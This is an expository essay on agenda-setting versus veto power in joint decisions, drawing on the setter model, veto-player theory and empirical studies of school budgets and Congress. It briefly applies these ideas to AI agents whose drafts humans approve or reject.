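# Agenda-setting power and veto power as tests of who controls a joint decision

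## Proposing, blocking and the fallback: the parts of a joint decision

Agenda-setting power is the ability to choose which option comes up for decision. Veto power is the right to block an option. Many institutions give these powers to different parties. For example, a school board writes a budget and local voters accept or reject it, or a legislature passes a bill and a president signs it or sends it back. Scholars of politics disagree about which role controls the result, and the question arises wherever one party drafts a proposal and another must approve it.

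The question of who controls a joint decision arises when an AI agent, meaning software that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, drafts an action and a person approves or refuses it before it takes effect. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the role the user plays, from the operator, who does most of the planning, to the observer, who can only switch the agent off. The approver is one step before the observer. In the paper's example of this role, a user asks for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. The agent plans the work, picks the articles and datasets, and chooses a format, a casual document with bullet points. It then asks the user to confirm the format. The user makes the final decision, but only on the one format the agent chose, so it is unclear which of them controls the format.

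Similar designs appear in settings with much higher stakes. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, requires human approval for every recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems. Each recommendation must come with reasons that the officer can trace back to the data, so that the officer can validate or reject it. In the hospitals that *From Tool to Agent* (2026) covers, AI systems suggested diagnoses and flagged anomalies while clinicians made the final decision. In finance, the same study found that the system had the authority to decide and workers had to explain its decisions to customers. A person can therefore be closely involved in a decision without having the right to refuse it. One participant from the study's management group called the AI recommendation "the starting point".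 This is only one worker's remark, but it illustrates how the party that chooses the starting point may have a large influence on the final decision, even when someone else approves it. The same difficulty could arise for users of brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands or text, if an AI proposed the words and the user confirmed them.

People seem to sense that control has several parts. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants judged separately how much work an AI should do, how far it should lead, and where authority over consequential decisions should stay.

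### Six rights

The terms "agenda power" and "veto power" each cover more than one right. The table lists six rights and shows how each would look in the case of the report.

| Right | What the holder can do | In the case of the report |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Choose the option that goes to a decision | The agent selects a casual format with bullet points |
| Gatekeeping | Keep an option out of consideration altogether | The agent never raises the possibility of a formal paper |
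| Amending | Change a proposal before the decision | The user keeps the bullet points and makes the tone formal |
| Choosing from a menu | Pick one of several options, or none | The user picks from a list of formats |
| Ratifying | Put a proposal into effect as it stands | The user confirms the format |
| Vetoing | Refuse a proposal, so that something else happens instead | The user rejects the format |

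The proposer chooses which option comes up, and political scientists often call this party the "agenda setter" or "setter". The blocker can stop a proposal by refusing it and is usually called a "veto player".

Gatekeeping and vetoing can both leave things as they are, but a gatekeeper acts before anyone else has worked on the option, while a blocker acts on a finished proposal. *Gatekeeping*, by Crombez and colleagues, compares two-stage decisions in which the same actor holds either one right or the other. It finds gatekeeping Pareto-inferior to an ordinary veto, which means that a switch to the veto would leave no party worse off and at least one better off. The difference in timing explains how this can happen. Suppose a committee expects the full assembly to rewrite its bill completely. If the committee has only a gate, it will hold the bill back, and the existing law will stay in place.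 If it has a veto, it can let the bill go, and the assembly has a reason to stop at a version the committee will accept. Where such a version exists, both sides may end up with something they prefer to the existing law. This leaves the question, also raised in the paper, of why any assembly would set up a gatekeeper.

Gatekeeping also differs from proposing. In *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, Shepsle and Weingast examined the committees of the US Congress, which can both sit on a bill (an "ex ante veto") and write one. Neither right secures the content of the law, because, as the published version points out, majorities can change a bill as they like once a committee releases it. Shepsle and Weingast traced the committees' lasting influence to the conference committee, which later reconciles the House and Senate versions of a bill. As Smith, Roberts and Vander Wielen explain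 the argument, members of the original committees dominate the conference, and the two chambers must then approve or reject its text without amendment. The members can use the conference to undo changes that other legislators made on the floor, so the other legislators have less reason to make them. This is the "ex post veto", because it comes after the floor has acted. On this account, the right to block late in the procedure protects a bill that the same people drafted earlier.

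Control over a joint decision depends largely on whether the party that receives a proposal can amend it. In the scheme of Feng and colleagues, a user who collaborates with the agent can edit its plan directly, and a user who acts as consultant can ask for changes. A user who acts as approver sees the plan for information only, and the agent consults them when it needs a password or a signature. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) sets a stricter standard. If a physician disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion, the tool must let the physician modify it, and the revised result must take effect. A right only to refuse would not meet this standard, because the physician could reject the wrong diagnosis but not replace it with their own.

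A menu gives a person more choice than a single offer does, but the person still depends on whoever drew it up. *Towards Selection as Power* (2026) uses Y for the set of all actions that the outside rules permit and S for the subset that the agent shows to the decision-maker (S ⊆ Y). An agent has selection power when it alone determines which members of Y enter S. It can then leave out permissible options, favour some through its scores or rankings, and shape the reasons given for each. The paper argues that this power can decide outcomes even where a later mechanism can veto the action. The claim rests on the definitions rather than an experiment, but it makes sense because a veto can remove an option from S and cannot add one from the rest of Y.

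### A cake and a constitution

The idea of giving these rights to different parties is much older than the models. In *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), Harrington described a constitution for a fictional country that closely resembled Great Britain. He explained its central principle with two girls sharing a cake. One cuts it and the other chooses a piece. The first girl cuts equally because the second would otherwise take the larger piece.

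Harrington thought that two girls sharing a cake, where one cuts and the other chooses, showed "the whole mystery of a commonwealth". In any group of twenty people, he supposed, about six will be wiser than the others. The six should form a senate, which debates and proposes, and the other fourteen should resolve, that is, decide. A senate that did both would be like a girl who both cuts the cake and chooses her piece, and so could take all of it. He also wanted the people to stay out of the debate. He credited Sparta's long life to a people that resolved and never debated, and blamed the ruin of Athens on a people that debated too often, though he offered little proof of either.

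The comparison between the cake and the senate is weak in one respect, which is that the senate may control only one of the two options. The girl who cuts the cake determines both pieces and gets the one her friend leaves, so she ends up with less cake if she cuts unevenly. When a senate sends the people a single bill, the other option is the existing law, which the senate may have had no part in making. The senate can therefore propose a selfish bill and lose nothing by it, as long as the people like the existing law even less.

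Nearly a century later, Montesquieu distinguished the power of resolving from the power of rejecting in *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty, with Regard to the Constitution*, the eleventh book of *The Spirit of Laws* (1748). The power of resolving is the right to ordain something by one's own authority or to amend what others have ordained. The power of rejecting, which the tribunes of Rome had, is the right to annul a resolution that someone else has taken. A party that can reject can also approve, he added, but its approval only declares that it does not intend to reject. On this view, ratifying and vetoing are two uses of one right, and a person who clicks "approve" on an agent's draft contributes nothing to its content.

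Montesquieu wanted the king to have the power of rejecting, so that he could defend his own position against the legislature, but thought that liberty would be lost if the king also had a share in resolving. The king did not need to propose laws, since he could turn down whatever he disliked. In this account, the power of rejecting protects what its holder already has but cannot bring about anything new. Montesquieu also saw that powers that can all stop one another ought to end in "repose or inaction". He trusted the pressure of events to make them move together, which the rights themselves do not guarantee.

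### The fallback and the parties' wishes

The value of refusing a proposal depends on the fallback, which is the outcome if the blocker says no. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, call this outcome the status quo or fall-back position, and the rule that sets it the reversion rule. They studied referendums in which an official, such as a school superintendent, proposes one spending figure that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending might drop to zero or return to last year's level. The law generally sets the fallback, and the official cannot change it.

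Oregon's school budgets show how arbitrary a fallback can be. School boards there needed voters' consent only for a budget above a statutory amount. Somewhat simplified, that amount was a base figure reflecting the district's spending in 1916, compounded at 6 percent a year since then. If voters rejected a larger budget in the 1970s, the district fell back to an amount based on its spending some sixty years earlier, so districts with similar needs could face very different fallbacks.

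With AI agents the fallback is often less clear. In the example of Feng and colleagues, a user who rejects the format of the report gets a list of other formats to choose from. The agent also asks for a key to an analysis tool, and if the user does not provide one, it changes the analysis to work without the tool. In that case the proposer itself selects the fallback, which Romer and Rosenthal's official could not do. A refusal might also mean that the agent does nothing, or that the user has to do the work alone. The refuse button may look the same in all these cases, but it gives the user very different amounts of power.

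A joint decision also depends on what each party wants. A party's ideal point is the outcome it likes best. *The Setter Model* (Rosenthal, 1990) describes it as the top of a curve that plots a voter's satisfaction against the size of the budget. If the curve rises to a single peak and then falls, the voter has single-peaked preferences, and the budget under the peak is the ideal point. Single-peaked preferences alone do not determine how the voter compares a budget that is slightly too small with one that is slightly too large. A common further assumption is that only the distance from the ideal point matters, so outcomes equally far in either direction are equally bad. A party with ideal point *i* then values an outcome *x* at −|*x* − *i*|, which falls as *x* moves away from *i*.

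In a simple example, two parties decide what share of a sum of money to spend on a project, so the possible outcomes lie on a line from 0 to 1. The fallback is 0, which means that they spend nothing if the blocker refuses. The proposer's ideal point is 1 and the blocker's is 0.3. The proposer values an outcome *x* at −|*x* − 1| and the blocker values it at −|*x* − 0.3|. The blocker is therefore indifferent between 0.2 and 0.4, while the proposer prefers 0.4. Both want to spend something, but the proposer wants to spend more than three times as much. If the proposer is an AI and the blocker is its user, the AI's ideal point is the outcome that its training and instructions favour most, and the distance from 0.3 to 1 is how far that outcome is from what the user wants.

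The three numbers alone are not enough to predict a result. According to Rosenthal, a prediction depends not only on the wishes of the proposer and the voters but also on the rules, whether voters look ahead or simply compare the options in front of them, and who knows what. The setter model makes the simplest assumptions about these. The proposer makes one offer, the blocker accepts or refuses it without amendment, both know all three numbers, and the blocker picks whichever it prefers of the offer and the fallback. Romer and Rosenthal likewise left out repeated votes and missing information, although they did not think these unimportant, because they wanted to see what control of the agenda does by itself. Under these assumptions, the three numbers determine what the proposer can get.

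There are four main answers to who controls the outcome in such a case. One is that the proposer does, because the proposer can offer whichever outcome it likes best among those the blocker would accept. Another is that the blocker does, because nothing can replace the fallback without the blocker's consent. Other writers place control with whoever limits which options come up, since no one can accept or refuse an option that never appears. The last answer is that control belongs to the party whose preferences affect the outcome, which can be tested by changing one party's ideal point, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the outcome changes.

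## The view that the proposer controls the decision

The argument that the proposer controls a joint decision starts from the case where anyone may make a proposal. Suppose that voters with single-peaked preferences must agree on one level of public spending. The winning figure is then the ideal point of the median voter, who has as many people wanting more as wanting less, because a majority prefers that figure to any other. Romer and Rosenthal pointed out that this result depends on competition among proposers. When one official alone writes the proposal, a voter who dislikes it cannot hold out for a better one, because nobody else may offer it.

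Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the official wants the largest budget that will pass. A school superintendent, for instance, may sincerely believe that schools deserve more money. The official looks for the highest figure that at least half of the voters like at least as well as the fallback. The problem is easy to solve by hand if a single blocker replaces the electorate.

### The best offer

The example of the two parties with money to spend has a general solution. The proposer's ideal point is still 1, the blocker's is *v*, and the fallback *q* lies below *v*.

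The blocker accepts an offer *x* if it is no further from *v* than the fallback *q* is, that is, if |*x* − *v*| ≤ *v* − *q*. Every offer from *q* to 2*v* − *q* meets this condition, since the two endpoints are equally far from *v*. The proposer wants to spend as much as possible, so it offers the smaller of 1 and 2*v* − *q*.

With *v* = 0.3 and *q* = 0, the offer is 0.6. The blocker is indifferent between this and the fallback because both are 0.3 from its ideal point. Romer and Rosenthal assumed that an indifferent voter says yes. This assumption matters little, because the proposer could offer 0.59, which the blocker would strictly prefer.

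The table shows how the outcome changes with the roles and the fallback.

| Proposer's ideal point | Blocker's ideal point | Fallback | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | No one can refuse | None | 1 |
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 1 |

In the first row, agreement reduces the proposer's distance from 1 to 0.4 but leaves the blocker no better off than if it had refused. The proposer gets the whole benefit, which is the main reason for saying that the proposer controls the decision.

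The second row swaps the roles but keeps the same wishes and fallback. The party that wants 1 would rather have any spending than none, so it accepts 0.3, which is exactly what the new proposer wants. The right to refuse doesn't help its holder here, since the outcome would be 0.3 without it. In the first row it does help, by lowering the outcome from 1 to 0.6.

The last row has a fallback that is worse for both parties than spending nothing, such as a half-finished building that they would have to pay to pull down. The formula gives 2 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the proposer offers 1. The blocker accepts, because 1 is 0.7 away from its ideal point and the fallback is 0.8 away. The result is the same as if the blocker had no veto, and with these ideal points that is true whenever the fallback is −0.4 or lower.

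### Why a bad fallback helps the proposer

In the example, lowering the fallback by 0.1 raises the outcome by 0.1, until the outcome reaches 1. Romer and Rosenthal proved a general version for an electorate with single-peaked preferences. As long as the fallback is below the median ideal point, lowering it either raises the budget that passes or leaves it unchanged. If the fallback is at or above the median ideal point, no majority will vote for more, so the official can do no better than the fallback.

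A large majority of voters may therefore be better off if the official can impose some tax without asking them, a result that Romer and Rosenthal called "seemingly perverse and paradoxical". Suppose that the official in the example may spend 0.2 on his own authority and needs consent only for more. The voter can no longer refuse the first 0.2, but the fallback rises from 0 to 0.2, and the official's best offer falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The voter ends up 0.1 from the ideal point instead of 0.3. If the official may spend 0.3 without consent, the voter gets exactly the preferred amount. Giving up part of the veto helps the voter because a fallback of zero taxes also means no money for schools, which the official can use as a threat.

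They make the same point with an example in which a highway department asks three voters to approve the cost of replacing an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the department can get them to spend on the new one. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size of the new bridge would not depend on the state of the old one, provided that the new bridge is worth building. When the old bridge is bad enough, the voters approve so much that all three would prefer to spend less. The decisive voter also changes with the condition of the old bridge and is often not the median voter.

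The model may also apply to legislatures. When Romer and Rosenthal wrote, Congress was considering a bill to eliminate waste by requiring the budgets of federal programmes to be justified from zero at least every five years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that the bill might increase waste in programmes that Congress could not bear to lose if agencies kept control of the proposals, because Congress would have to choose between an agency's request and no programme at all.

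An official who could choose the fallback as well as the proposal would be much more powerful. In the example, he could get everything he wanted by threatening a fallback of −0.4 or worse. Similarly, a legislature that sets the fallback by law has a large influence on the decision, even though it neither proposes nor votes. The setter model therefore gives the proposer an advantage, but someone else may determine its size.

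### School budgets in Oregon

If proposals compete freely, the fallback should have no effect on what voters approve. If an official has a monopoly on proposals, districts with a low fallback should spend more, other things being equal. Oregon's formula for the fallback made it possible to compare these two predictions.

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 Oregon districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. They used a typical household's income, share of the cost and number of children at school to estimate the spending it would want, and then tested whether the fallback helped to explain the budgets. They estimated that a district could not keep its schools open on less than about $211 per student, with a standard error of nearly $39. Districts with a fallback just below this level proposed 14.3 percent more than those with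 a fallback just above it. Earlier estimates by Romer and Rosenthal, also from 1982, had shown that including the fallback improved significantly on the usual model of the median voter's demand.

The threat to close the schools was real, since some Oregon districts had shut theirs for several months after a failed referendum, although this was rare, as the model predicts. Ladha and colleagues also found that voters acted as if state aid, which averaged $229 per student, did not exist. Since the aid was part of the fallback, voters thought that refusal would leave the schools with less money than it would. Part of the proposer's advantage therefore came from this mistaken belief.

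The Oregon results fit the model less well in two respects. First, an official who knew the voters' preferences and turnout would win every referendum by a narrow margin, yet 42 of the 111 districts lost their first vote. Ladha and colleagues estimate that a proposal $50 per student too high would lower the expected yes vote from 53.5 to 44.6 percent. The typical error was only about $40 on an average proposal of $957, but the votes were close enough for an error of that size to matter.

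The model also allows only one offer, whereas Oregon's districts could hold several referendums in a year. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal 1979) had extended the model to a sequence of elections, which implied that a proposer should start high and come down after each defeat. Ladha and colleagues found little sign of this. Of the 42 districts that lost the first vote, 16 proposed the same figure again and three raised it slightly. Only ten cut it by more than 2 percent. Even so, 25 of the 42 passed a budget on the second attempt, 13 on the third and the last four on the fourth.

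Ladha and colleagues suggested that more supporters turned out once the schools were in danger, and that some opponents may have changed their minds as closure came nearer. They cited a Michigan district where voters rejected a budget and then passed an identical one, apparently because more women with school-age children voted the second time. If this explanation is right, the threat grew stronger with each refusal, so the proposers did not need to make concessions. However, few districts held several votes, and the study could not settle the matter.

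A change in Oregon's law provided a second test. Before 1987, the fallback was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" set it at no less than the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) used the change to revisit the model in *The twilight of the setter*. They found that although school boards still wrote the proposals, the safety net sharply limited the boards' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. This evidence is in some ways better than the comparison between districts, because districts with a low fallback may also differ from others in ways that the 1971 data do not record.

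Proposers' influence varies from place to place. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley examined referendums in 544 New York school districts for 1975–76. Large districts behaved more like the model's budget-maximizing official, while proposals in small districts came closer to what the median voter wanted. In *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, Stevens and Mason (1996) found that the median voter's characteristics and the decisions of school boards and administrators both mattered in Oregon referendums from 1981 to 1986.

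### When several members may propose

The setter model gives one party a permanent monopoly on proposals, but in many committees any member might make the next one. *Proposal Rights and Political Power* (Kalandrakis 2006) compares how much the chance to propose and the right to vote matter in such committees. It shows that indices of voting power, which lawyers and constitutional scholars have applied to real institutions, can be very misleading because they calculate a member's power from the voting rule alone.

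In his model, the members of a committee divide a fixed sum. In each round, one member is chosen at random to propose a division, and each member's probability of being chosen is fixed. The division takes effect if enough members vote for it under the committee's rule. Otherwise there is another round, and members value money less the later it arrives. A member's power is the share he or she can expect before the first proposer is chosen.

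Kalandrakis proved that the right probabilities of proposing can produce any division of power, for any degree of impatience and any voting rule in which adding supporters never defeats a proposal. The earlier working paper, Kalandrakis (2004), gives two examples.

The first is a committee of four in which one member has a veto and two of the other three must also agree. All four value a dollar in the next round at half a dollar today. The member with the veto can expect the same share as the others, exactly a quarter of the total, if that member proposes a fifth of the time and the others each propose somewhat more often. A member who expects a quarter next round will accept an eighth now, so whoever proposes gives an eighth each to the two members whose votes are needed and keeps three quarters. The member with the veto therefore receives three quarters a fifth of the time and an eighth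 otherwise, which averages a quarter.

In the second example, one of three members is a dictator, whose vote alone decides whether a proposal passes. The dictator is also more patient than the others, which normally helps in bargaining. Kalandrakis gave the dictator only about a 3 percent chance of proposing and divided the rest equally between the other two. The dictator can then expect one ninth of the money and the others four ninths each.

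The dictator accepts so little because a refusal leads to another round in which someone else will almost certainly propose. The dictator values that round at three quarters of one ninth, or one twelfth, and so accepts an offer of one twelfth, leaving the proposer eleven twelfths. The reasoning resembles that of the setter model, except that the fallback here is the next round, which is worth little to the dictator because of how proposal rights are distributed. A dictator who never had a chance to propose would get nothing in this model.

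Kalandrakis claims that proposal rights can offset any voting rule, while the reverse is not generally true. For example, if two impatient members each propose half of the time, no voting rule will give one of them the entire sum. Votes still matter in his account, because changing the voting rule while proposal rights are held fixed changes what members can expect.

The theorem shows what a designer of institutions could do, but it does not measure how power is distributed in real committees. Kalandrakis accepted that members with more votes often have more chances to propose, but he gave the European Union as an exception. At the time, large and small countries took equal turns in the presidency of the Council of Ministers, although the Council weighted their votes by population.

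### Road money in Congress

Knight (2005), in *Estimating the Value of Proposal Power*, measured what the right to propose was worth to members of the US House of Representatives. In 1991 and 1998 the House approved about $5 billion and $8 billion, respectively, for specific transport projects in members' districts. The transportation committee drew up the list of projects. Members could vote on the list but could not offer a rival one, so the committee was close to a monopoly proposer.

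Knight's working paper *Bargaining in Legislatures* (2004) reports that in 1991 the average district with a representative on the committee received $54.8 million, while the average for other districts was $6.1 million, both in 1998 dollars. In 1998 the averages were $38.5 million and $13.8 million. A seat on the committee was therefore worth about $48.7 million per district in 1991 and $24.6 million in 1998.

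Districts with committee seats might have received more money even without them, because representatives whose districts need roads may seek those seats. Knight partly addressed this by following districts over time. He matched 394 districts across the two years, of which 35 gained a seat on the committee and 26 lost one, and still estimated the value of a seat at about $33 million. The matches are only approximate because the boundaries had moved between the two bills. Knight also found that membership of the majority party did not explain the pattern.

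The results matched the theory less well on exact amounts. Knight used a bargaining model from the same family as Kalandrakis's, in which the proposer pays just enough members to get a majority and leaves the rest with nothing. Given the number of districts that received money, the model implied that a committee seat should have been worth at least $57.2 million in 1991 and $20.1 million in 1998. The 1998 estimate is consistent with this. Although the committee took a great deal, the 1991 estimate is too low by more than chance would easily explain.

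In 1998 the committee also shared the money more widely than a bare majority required, with 82 percent of districts receiving something. Knight suggests this may be because the committee faced rivals that year. One representative had permission to move that the House strike out every project, and President Clinton had threatened to veto the whole bill. A proposer who expects such attacks may need more supporters than a bare majority. That would fit the smaller value of a committee seat in 1998, but two bills are too few to show what caused the difference.

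The House itself gave the committee its monopoly by approving rules that limited amendments, by 302 to 102 in 1991 and by 357 to 61 in 1998. This is surprising, because most members were not on the committee. Knight attributes their agreement to the committee having published its list of projects before the House voted on the rules. Representatives with more money for their districts were more likely to vote for the restrictions, perhaps because they might have lost their projects in an open contest. The committee's power to propose thus depended on the consent of a majority, which it could use the proposal to obtain.

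### Whether proposers can impose their choice

Knight noted that proposers in bargaining experiments also tend to keep less than theory predicts. This matters for the claim that the proposer is in control, because the setter model assumes that the proposer can push the blocker to the point of indifference. Romer and Rosenthal drew on the economist William Niskanen, whose theory of bureaucracy made the same assumption about government agencies and legislatures. Miller and Moe questioned this assumption on theoretical grounds in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*. They worked through the range of bargains an agency and a legislature might reach and concluded that an agency seeking the largest possible budget will not necessarily produce too much.

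Eavey and Miller tested the assumption experimentally in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control* (1984). They gave one participant a monopoly on a voting body's agenda and asked whether that participant could impose his or her favorite among the outcomes that would beat the fallback. They found that the monopoly let its holder bargain with the voters but not dictate the outcome.

The numerical example suggests why. At an offer of 0.6, the blocker loses nothing by refusing, while the proposer would fall from 0.6 to 0. A blocker who understands this could threaten to refuse unless the offer is nearer to 0.3. The setter model rules this out, because its blocker cannot make demands and accepts anything at least as good as the fallback. But in ultimatum game experiments, people sometimes turn down offers that would leave them better off. If the blocker can bargain, the outcome could be anywhere between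 0.3 and 0.6.

Proposers may also do better than the model predicts. A proposer who will hold the role again can reward or punish people later for how they vote now. *How An Agenda Setter Induces Legislators to Adopt Policies They Oppose* (Dahm and Glazer, 2012) shows that such a proposer can get a majority to pass a measure that its members like less than the fallback. Rosenthal himself wrote that the setter model places "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process".

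Other experiments support a more modest version of the view. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reported that agenda control alone can be enough to determine a group's decision, within limits that were still unknown. Altfeld and Miller (1984), in *Sources of Bureaucratic Influence*, varied agenda control and expertise separately in the same kind of committee, and their initial results suggested that a monopoly on either could influence the committee's choice. When an agency both writes the proposals and knows more than the legislature, some of its influence may therefore come from its knowledge, which makes it harder to tell how much comes from the right to propose.

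Romer and Rosenthal wondered whether competition for the role of proposer would bring the outcome back to what the median voter wants. Eavey (1987), in *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control*, tested a version of this idea with three-person committees and more than one source of proposals. Her results suggest that adding a second agency to do the same job is not enough.

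## The view that whoever can block controls the decision

The proposer in the setter model can choose only among outcomes the blocker will accept. Those who think the blocker controls the decision start from this limit, and the political scientist George Tsebelis built the best-known theory of it. In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), he defined a veto player as any individual or group whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. This includes more than the party that says yes or no at the end. In the example of the two parties with money to spend, both are veto players, since the one that writes the proposal can also keep the fallback by writing nothing.

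Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, sorted countries by their veto players, meaning those who can stop a law, while political scientists usually sort them by form of government or number of parties. Italy and the United States have little in common on the usual measures, but both have several veto players. In the United States these are the president, the House and the Senate, and in Italy they are the parties of the governing coalition. Britain and Greece had only one at the time, the party in government. Tsebelis therefore expected laws to be harder to change in Italy and the United States.

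### The winset and the range that cannot move

The winset is the set of outcomes that every veto player prefers to the fallback. When it is small, large changes are impossible, a condition Tsebelis calls policy stability.

In the example, the proposer wants 1 and the blocker wants 0.3. The winset runs from 0 to 0.6 if the fallback is 0, but only from 0.2 to 0.4 if the fallback is 0.2. The table also shows what would happen if the parties swapped roles.

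| Fallback | Winset | Outcome if the party that wants 1 proposes | Outcome if the party that wants 0.3 proposes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.4 to 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Anywhere from 0.3 to 1 | Empty | The fallback | The fallback | 0 |

The last column shows the value of the right to propose, which shrinks with the winset. Tsebelis concludes that agenda-setting power decreases as policy stability increases, so it makes no difference who writes the proposals when no change is possible.

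A fallback between 0.3 and 1 cannot move, because any change would take the outcome further from at least one party's ideal point, and that party would refuse. This range is as long as the distance between the two ideal points, so two parties that want nearly the same thing can change almost any fallback. The more their aims differ, the more often they have to keep the fallback.

The number of vetoes matters less than where their holders stand. Suppose a third party with an ideal point of 0.6 also has a veto. It would accept anything from 0 to 1.2, so the winset is still 0 to 0.6, and its veto has no effect. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, says the other two "absorb" such a party. A third party at 0.1 would cut the winset to between 0 and 0.2. French presidents have been in both positions. A president from the same majority as the government is absorbed, but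 when François Mitterrand governed alongside a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its ordinances. The majority then introduced the same measures as ordinary bills, which he could not veto.

The history of the European Union fits the theory well. Until 1987 its governments in practice decided by unanimity, so each had a veto. The Single European Act replaced this with qualified majority voting, and within five years the Union had passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market. The American record fits less well. The political scientist David Mayhew found that Congress passed about as many significant laws when one party held both Congress and the presidency as when control was divided. Tsebelis answers that the Senate's filibuster lets 40 senators block almost any important bill, so the minority party has a veto even under unified government. This is plausible, but he offered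 this explanation after Mayhew's finding was known.

The rule that more veto players mean less change also has an exception. In the example, if the party that wants 0.3 could decide alone, it would move the outcome from 0 to 0.3. If a second party that wants 1 gains both a veto and the right to propose, the outcome moves to 0.6. Gehlbach and Malesky (2007), in *The Role of Veto Players in Economic Reform*, show that this can happen when everyone wants change in the same direction and the newcomer, who writes the proposals, wants more of it. Among the 24 formerly communist countries they studied, those with more veto players reformed faster when the economy was still largely unreformed, but more slowly once the first reforms were complete. They could not always tell who controlled the agenda, so the evidence supports their explanation only indirectly.

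### The case for the blocker

The best argument that the blocker controls the decision is that the fallback stays in place until the blocker agrees to replace it, however skilfully the proposer writes and however much it wants a change. The sociologist James Coleman treated this power to prevent action as a form of power in its own right.

A veto also affects proposals that nobody refuses. In the example, the veto lowers the offer from 1 to 0.6, but an observer who counted refusals would find none and might conclude that the veto had no effect. If the fallback is 0.3, the blocker does even better, because it already has its favourite outcome and can keep it by refusing any change for as long as the rules last.

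However, the proposer can also keep the fallback by making no offer, so the need for consent does not by itself distinguish the blocker from the proposer. Each party's advantage depends on how much it likes the fallback. If the fallback is 1, the party that wants 0.3 still has its veto, but the other party is content and will never propose anything lower. The claim that blocking is control is therefore strongest where the blocker is happy with the fallback. It also depends on the fallback staying the same, whereas in many institutions each decision becomes the fallback for the next one.

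Tsebelis writes that veto players "just slow down or facilitate policy changes", and that the content of a new policy depends mostly on which of them controls the agenda. On government debt, for example, he expects many veto players to preserve whatever the country is used to, which means high deficits in Italy and low ones in Switzerland. Some economists argue instead that many veto players cause high deficits, because each protects its own spending.

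When the parties are stuck, someone else may gain control. Suppose a court can interpret the law so that the fallback becomes 0.5 or 0.8. The two parties could not change either result, because one of them would always refuse. Tsebelis uses this reasoning to explain why American courts have been able to make policy. The Supreme Court ordered the desegregation of schools when, in his view, the other branches had too many vetoes to make such a decision easily. Those vetoes then protected a policy that none of their holders had written.

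### A veto can hold back but not bring about

If a veto preserves the fallback, it should be more useful to someone who wants less change than to someone who wants more. Kiewiet and McCubbins tested this in *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions*, using the annual bills that fund American government agencies. Congress writes the bills, and the president can only sign or veto them. If there is no agreement by the start of the financial year, Congress normally passes a stopgap, which by long custom funds each agency at last year's rate or the rate in the new bill, whichever is lower.

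The fallback is therefore usually low. A president who wants to give an agency less money than Congress does can threaten to veto the bill, and Congress may reduce the amount to avoid the stopgap. A president who wants to give it more cannot use this threat effectively, because Congress knows that a veto would leave the agency with even less money, so it can ignore him.

Congress can also override a veto with a two-thirds majority, which limits the president further. Suppose the president wants 0.3, most of Congress wants 1, and the member whose vote completes the two-thirds wants 0.4. That member likes 0.8 as much as the fallback of 0, so they would vote to override a veto of anything up to 0.8. Congress can then pass 0.8 instead of 0.6, the most the president would accept.

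Kiewiet and McCubbins compared presidents' budget requests with final appropriations for 43 agencies from 1948 to 1979. When the president wanted less than Congress, a request 1 percent higher was associated with a final sum about 1 percent higher. When he wanted more, the same increase was associated with a rise of less than half a percent. A larger share of Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee was associated with higher spending only when the president wanted more than Congress. Presidents vetoed 18 appropriations bills in those years, never because a bill spent too little.

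These results support the asymmetry, but they have weaknesses. Kiewiet and McCubbins could not observe what members of Congress wanted, so they inferred which side wanted more by comparing the president's request with the final sum. They admit that a president who wants less has a reason to ask for less than he wants, although they think voters and experience would discourage this. Even when the president was in the weak position, his requests had some effect, which the veto cannot explain. Presidents have other means of persuasion, such as public opinion and favours.

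The custom of the low stopgap keeps funding from falling to zero. Without it, the Appropriations Committee could offer Congress and the president almost anything, as the superintendents in Oregon could when the alternative was a closed school. Kiewiet and McCubbins see the custom, which limits the proposer by improving the fallback, as insurance for other members against this kind of extortion.

The asymmetry does not always favour low spending. Some farm price supports would revert to levels that Congress set in 1938, which are far above the current ones. In that case, the president's veto helps him only if he wants to spend more than Congress does. In general, a veto can pull the outcome towards the fallback but never away from it. As a simpler sign of the veto's limits, Tsebelis notes that American presidents keep asking for the right to veto single items in a bill.

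A veto can improve a proposal. *Veto Players and Policy Entrepreneurship* (Hirsch and Shotts, 2015) adds quality to the usual model, meaning features of a proposal that everyone values, such as lower cost or less corruption. Quality takes resources to develop, and nobody can transfer it from one proposal to a rival version.

In the example, the fallback is now 0.3, which the blocker likes best, so an ordinary proposal for 1 would fail. Suppose the proposer can improve the project by an amount worth 0.7 to everyone. The blocker is then indifferent between the fallback and the improved project at 1, because the improvement makes up for the distance of 0.7. If each unit of quality costs the proposer 1.5, the improvement costs it 1.05. It gains 0.7 from the better project and 0.7 from reaching its ideal point, a total of 1.4, so the work is worth doing. If the blocker had no veto, the proposer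 would take 1 and develop nothing.

In this example, the blocker's resistance leaves it no better off but benefits anyone else who values the proposal's quality. Hirsch and Shotts find that a centrist decision-maker can benefit in this way from a veto player on one side, but only if the proposer is skilled and very dissatisfied with the fallback. If the proposer is less able or fairly content, the veto just causes gridlock. The proposer creates the quality and decides whether it is worth the effort.

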